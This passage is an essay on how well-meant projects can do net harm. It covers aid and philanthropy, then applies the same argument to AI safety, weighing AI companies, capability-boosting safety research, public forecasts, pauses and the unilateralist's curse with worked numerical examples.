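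In the class of 1,000 programmes, someone who stops the harmful one does 5,000 units of good, as much as fifty of the best programmes. A campaign with a 2% chance of stopping it has an expected value of 100, the same as one of the best programmes. An ordinary donor who picks a programme at random can expect −3.11 units. Learning only which programme to avoid raises this to 1.89, whereas finding one of the nine best raises it to 100. So a donor who controls only her own money still benefits most from research that finds successes. Downside research is most useful to people who can influence what others do, such as regulators, large funders and advisers to governments.

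Checking an intervention for possible harms beforehand can also be cheap. Testing the groundwater for arsenic before drilling would have cost very little compared with the wells, let alone the damage from the poisoning.

The full 5,000 is an upper limit, though. The counterfactual impact is smaller if somebody else would have stopped the project anyway, or if the people behind it go on to do something nearly as harmful. The reasoning that puts stopping a terrible project in the right tail also puts stopping a wonderful one in the left tail, which complicates matters for anyone trying to prevent disasters. For example, someone who had talked governments out of the smallpox campaign because it was too risky would have done enormous harm.

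Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the harmful programme and wrongly blocks one in twenty of the others. She gains 4,000 units on average and loses about 95. Reviewers may be most suspicious of unusual and ambitious projects, but even if her false alarms fall on the nine best programmes, she loses 900 and still gains far more than she loses. If the worst programme would have done only 500 units of harm, however, she gains just 400 against the same loss of 900, and her reviews do more harm than good. The case for downside research therefore depends on the left tail being heavy and on reviewers being able to distinguish dangerous projects from merely unusual ones.

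### The institutional critique

Writers from Mary Wollstonecraft and Karl Marx to Martin Luther King complained that charity relieves the symptoms of poverty but leaves its causes in place. The institutional critique is a similar complaint about effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi describes it as the objection that the movement neglects interventions that affect large-scale institutions. He rejects the philosopher Alexander Dietz's version, which relies on a theoretical problem for act-utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences), and proposes his own.

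Much of the critique is that effective altruists miss opportunities, since reforming a trade rule or a tax system might do more good than handing out bed nets. Effective altruists can accept this without changing their principles, because they can fund reform where it looks like the best option. MacAskill's examples of what $10,000 can achieve include sparing people a total of 20 years of unnecessary imprisonment through criminal justice reform. *Cause profile global health and development* concedes that politics may perpetuate inequality, but suggests that extra money may still do more good if it goes directly to the very poorest. Freiman (2025) argues in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* that the prevailing versions of the critique are mistaken, including the charge that effective altruists neglect root causes.

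None of these answers deals with the possibility that the charity itself does damage. Here Kokotajlo and Oprea concede that if whole classes of giving, such as food aid, can do net harm, an effective altruist might do the most good by stopping a harmful project, possibly one of her own, rather than by founding a charity or donating to the best existing one.

This concession affects whether critics must propose an alternative. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has complained that critics of effective altruism too often fail to offer a workable one. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) responds that they would not need to if the movement did more harm than good. Its author is willing to stipulate that GiveWell is a net benefit, but doubts that this is obvious of a movement committed to earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and to longtermism, which gives priority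 to the distant future. On Kokotajlo and Oprea's account, a critic can make a complete recommendation by advising people to stop doing something, and this can be better than every positive proposal available.

Still, Kokotajlo and Oprea concede less than some critics want. The possibility that food aid is net-negative is not evidence that it is, and a critic who believes so has to estimate the harm just as a charity has to estimate the good. Their argument also relies on adding up benefits and harms, an approach many critics object to. *Effective altruism's blind spot*, a commentary that discusses cash transfers and bednets, argues that the movement systematically underestimates negative unintended effects, partly because its methods favour outcomes that are easy to measure. Kokotajlo and Oprea's reasoning supports that complaint. The commentary's other question, "effective for whom?", is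 about who bears the harm, which a better estimate of the total doesn't show.

The left tail can weaken a common defence of billionaire philanthropy. Critics object that large foundations shape public life without answering to the public, and that they draw attention away from problems such as tax avoidance. Defenders, including the blogger Scott Alexander, reply that the sums are tiny. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism?* reports that the top 50 American donors gave $16 billion in 2024, when the federal budget was almost $7 trillion, some 400 times as much. This comparison would be reassuring if impact were roughly proportional to spending, but effective altruists believe that it isn't. The smallpox campaign cost about $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of what those donors gave in one year, and saved tens of millions of lives. Anyone who thinks that such a sum can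 do that much good can't rule out great harm just because the sum is small. The defenders' other point, that private money can help where government policy fails, is a better reply, but it has to be shown for particular donors and causes.

### Reception

Scopus, a large database of scholarly citations, listed only one citation of Kokotajlo and Oprea's paper in mid-2026, more than five years after publication. That count understates the paper's readership because Scopus doesn't track blogs and online forums, where effective altruists conduct much of their debate and some have discussed the paper. The smallpox defence and the institutional critique both have much larger literatures, and the paper's argument about the left tail has so far had little visible effect on either.

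## What the argument implies for attempts to make AI go well

None of Kokotajlo and Oprea's six arguments for heavy tails depends on a claim about AI, and their conclusions concern effectiveness research, foreign aid, philanthropy and the institutional critique. Later readers applied the argument about the left tail to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Using it to judge the AI companies and policies of 2025 and 2026 is also a later application. Kokotajlo went on to work at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

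Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, asks the paper's question about AI without drawing on the paper. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, and says he could easily change his mind.

### Why AI is a hard case

If advanced AI could kill all 8 billion people now alive, a project that lowers the chance of this by a thousandth of a percentage point saves 80,000 of them in expectation, and one that raises it by the same amount kills as many. Nobody can measure a change that small, and it is often unclear even whether a project raises or lowers the risk.

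Holden Karnofsky, whom Schmied quotes, thinks the odds that attempts to make AI go well will turn out well are "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even. One would need something like 5,000 independent past cases to distinguish a 51% chance of helping from a 49% chance using a track record. There is only one history of AI, and its largest consequences presumably lie ahead.

Mistakes may also be permanent. Many harmful projects stay small because somebody notices the harm and stops them, as when schools drop a teaching method that fails. But nobody can unpublish a technique or easily remove a new competitor from a race, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

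### Safety-minded AI companies

Anthropic is the most disputed case. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, while warning that such models could be catastrophic. The company calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage that the online commenter kouteiheika quotes and ridicules. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. A company at the frontier can study dangerous behaviour in the models that show it, and rivals may copy its precautions.

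According to Schmied, AI safety activity contributed to varying extents to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics say these companies sped up the race they feared. If that made dangerous AI arrive sooner, some of the AI safety movement's most consequential work may belong in the left tail, among the most harmful altruistic efforts.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public attack on Anthropic called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to court investors, and quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the statement has more than 1,000 signatures and that Anthropic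 raised over $81 billion when it went public the day after the statement appeared.

Some of the criticism comes from inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said that both companies care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1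 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, but assessing the charge requires comparing the actual world with one in which Anthropic never existed. In that world, the same researchers might have achieved a similar acceleration somewhere else. The standard reply to the critics is that the people now at the safety-minded laboratories would otherwise have worked at companies with a weaker safety culture.

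Some evidence suggests that the difference in care is real. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) all failed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, also signed the statement against Anthropic. This is consistent with the ranking, because a company can be more careful than its reckless competitors and still be unsafe.

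The index grades policies and practices, though, and nobody knows how many points correspond to a given reduction in risk. Competition can also reduce the difference. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

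The company's effect on risk depends heavily on how much of its work would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without the company. If none of its work would have happened elsewhere, the extra speed raises the risk by 10 percentage points. This increase shrinks in proportion to the share of the work that would have happened anyway. The company's greater care lowers the risk by 3 points if its standards hold, and by 1 point if competition erodes them.

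| Share of the work that would have happened anyway | Risk if standards hold | Risk if standards erode |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 20% |
| 70% | 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 22% | 24% |

Defenders are therefore right only if most of the work would have happened without the company and the company stays more careful than those who would otherwise have done it. Critics need the founders to have been hard to replace, or the safety benefit to be small. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, another signatory, argues the second point in a comment on Schmied's list. He thinks companies such as Anthropic recruit naive young effective altruists for "safety work" that is little more than corporate virtue-signalling.

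Counting people also leaves out rivalry. A separate company competes with Google in a way that Google's own researchers don't, even if everyone at that company would have worked on AI anyway. This weakens the standard reply considerably, especially for the second and third laboratories.

Whether it was right to found Anthropic is a different question from what Anthropic should do now. Closing the company wouldn't undo the effects of founding it, because rivals have its published ideas and could hire its staff. But the premise that powerful AI is "coming regardless" is more convincing for a small newcomer than for a leader. Schmied thinks Anthropic has taken the lead, and if so, slowing down would affect how soon the most capable models arrive.

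The evidence from 2026 favours the critics on speed and the erosion of promises, and the defenders on whether these companies are relatively careful. But it doesn't settle how much of the work would have happened anyway, so we can't confidently place the companies in either tail.

### Safety research that also makes models more capable

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a safety method. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. The method made models better behaved and much more useful, which helped turn them into products that attract investment. Schmied notes that people used to worry about this effect with human feedback, and now worry about it with interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations of what models can do.

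The value of safety research depends on how much it speeds up safety methods relative to dangerous AI. Suppose safety methods will be ready in ten years and dangerous AI in eight. Research that brings safety methods forward by six months and dangerous AI by one month narrows the gap from 24 months to 19. If it brings both forward by three months, the gap stays the same, but governments have three months less to prepare. Research that mostly makes a product easier to sell can widen the gap even if it solves a real safety problem.

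METR's assessment is an example of the dilemma. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, publishing the full evidence would have helped the public judge the danger, but it would also have helped rivals increase it. If Anthropic overstated that risk, it withheld the evidence for little benefit. Outsiders cannot check which is true.

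AI companies also hope to use AI to speed up safety research. But AI speeds up everything else too, so this plan works only if safety research speeds up at least as much. Kokotajlo's organisation responded to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland calls such plans nebulous and doubts that they will make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two.

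The risk that safety work will speed up AI capabilities is a reason to choose among safety projects, but a poor reason to abandon them all. A small safety team does little to speed up an industry that already spends enormous sums on capabilities, and it may be one of only a few groups working on a particular danger. This reasoning is weaker if every company would adopt the team's method within weeks for commercial reasons.

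### Public warnings and forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might exceed human abilities within a few years. It has two endings, one in which the leading developers slow down and one in which they race. Around a million people visited the website within weeks. A warning like this could give governments and the public time to prepare for something they would otherwise notice too late.

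The forecast could also backfire. Much of its plot concerns an arms race between an American company and a Chinese one, so a reader could conclude that America has to win. Warnings also draw attention to how powerful the technology might become. Most readers of a forecast do nothing about it, and its total effect may depend on a handful who found a company, fund one or advise a president. An author can learn almost nothing about those few from thousands of approving comments.

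Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. These remarks guard against misreading, but neither is an estimate of the harm the scenario could do, and even an accurate forecast can encourage a race.

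Another possible harm is lost credibility. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. So far events have not discredited the forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But Kokotajlo's credibility is still at stake, because he expects superintelligence in 2027, as he said in a conversation recorded in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

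It is easier to show that warnings attract attention than that they change policy. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew praise from people as far apart as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and a congressman held it up in the chamber, according to an anniversary post of the same title (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). That breadth is mild evidence against the fear that warnings would turn AI safety into a partisan cause, but it is not evidence that development slowed.

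### Regulation and pauses

A pause could give researchers time to make AI safe and governments time to agree on rules. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it can without losing. He quotes Amodei, who thinks stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The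 two disagree about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks it needs a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down in America alone wouldn't be enough.

Pausing AI development also has a left tail, a chance of very bad outcomes. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably end that momentum and make it very hard to restart. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

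Suppose a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and that never resuming would be as bad as the catastrophe. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 80%. With one, it is 85.5% if the chance of never resuming is 5%, and 76.5% if that chance is 15%. The pause improves the odds as long as the chance of never resuming is below about 11%. Someone who thinks humanity could live well without superintelligence would accept a far higher chance of never resuming. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can reverse a pause and how bad it would be if they couldn't.

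Regulation can also do damage by concentrating power. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful models may reduce some risks, but the danger of concentrated power calls for wider access and more transparency. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French company Mistral, which came last in the safety index, similarly warned against a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. Mistral has an obvious interest in saying so, but the danger doesn't depend on its motives. A badly designed rule could protect the largest companies from competition without restricting their most dangerous work.

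### When anyone can act alone

One person or group can found an AI company, publish a technique or release a model without anyone else's agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much action even when everybody has good intentions. If each agent acts on her own judgement, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

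Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good. If they err independently, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty groups, it is about 88%. If they all rely on the same report and err only when it is wrong, the chance stays at 10%, but consulting one another won't help them catch the error.

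Good but unusual projects complicate the remedy, because many groups may not recognise that they are good. Suppose each of the ten groups has a 40% chance of approving such a project. The table shows what happens if an act needs approval from more than one group.

| Approvals needed | Harmful act goes ahead | Good but unusual act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |
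| 6 | 0.01% | 17% |

Requiring a second and third opinion prevents most of the harm while blocking a modest share of the good projects, whereas a majority rule also blocks most of the good ones. Requiring three approvals is best if harmful and beneficial projects are equally common and their effects are equally large, and requiring four is best if the harm is ten times as large as the benefit.

People can apply the same reasoning without a formal rule. On these numbers, a group that began with no idea whether a project was good, and then approved it, should be 80% confident in it. If the group then learns that the other nine considered the project and declined, its confidence should fall to about 9%. A founder therefore has good reason to ask why nobody else has started the company she has in mind. If nobody else has thought of it, she learns nothing from their inaction.

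Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage acting alone. Armstrong (2016) replies that existing institutions can do much to discourage it, because long negotiations, such as those over pollution, make the parties share their information and estimates of the benefits. He also observes that institutions adapt to past problems, which makes them less reliable for a danger with no precedent.

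Restraint has the opposite problem when it requires everyone's consent. If ten groups must all approve a treaty and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. The most pessimistic group then decides the outcome, so the advice to defer to others can't simply mean always deferring to the most cautious party.

### Caution and its costs

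The argument implies that someone who wants to help AI go well should consult people who are likely to disagree with her, prefer steps she can reverse, and estimate the worst plausible results as carefully as the best. A funder can pay a new company in stages and make later payments depend on what outside evaluators find. A researcher can show a method to a few colleagues before publishing it. Someone who campaigns for a pause in AI development can specify in advance what would justify ending it.

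Consulting advisers before starting a project can greatly raise its expected value. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, for an expected value of 100. If advisers would stop 60% of the harmful cases and never block a good one, consulting them raises the expected value to 370. But if the opportunity has more than a 73% chance of disappearing during the consultation, it is better to go ahead at once.

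Excessive caution about AI also has a left tail of very bad outcomes. A safety researcher who stays silent for fear of spillovers may withhold a method that would have prevented a disaster, and a government that waits for certainty may wait until it is too late to act. Karnofsky, despite his view of the odds, told an interviewer that he was excited to work on AI safety and had to live with the possibility that his overall impact would be negative.

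How much harm a delay does depends heavily on when dangerous AI will arrive. On Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. On that schedule a year of consultation would do little harm, but on Christiano's it could use up all the time left before dangerous AI arrives.
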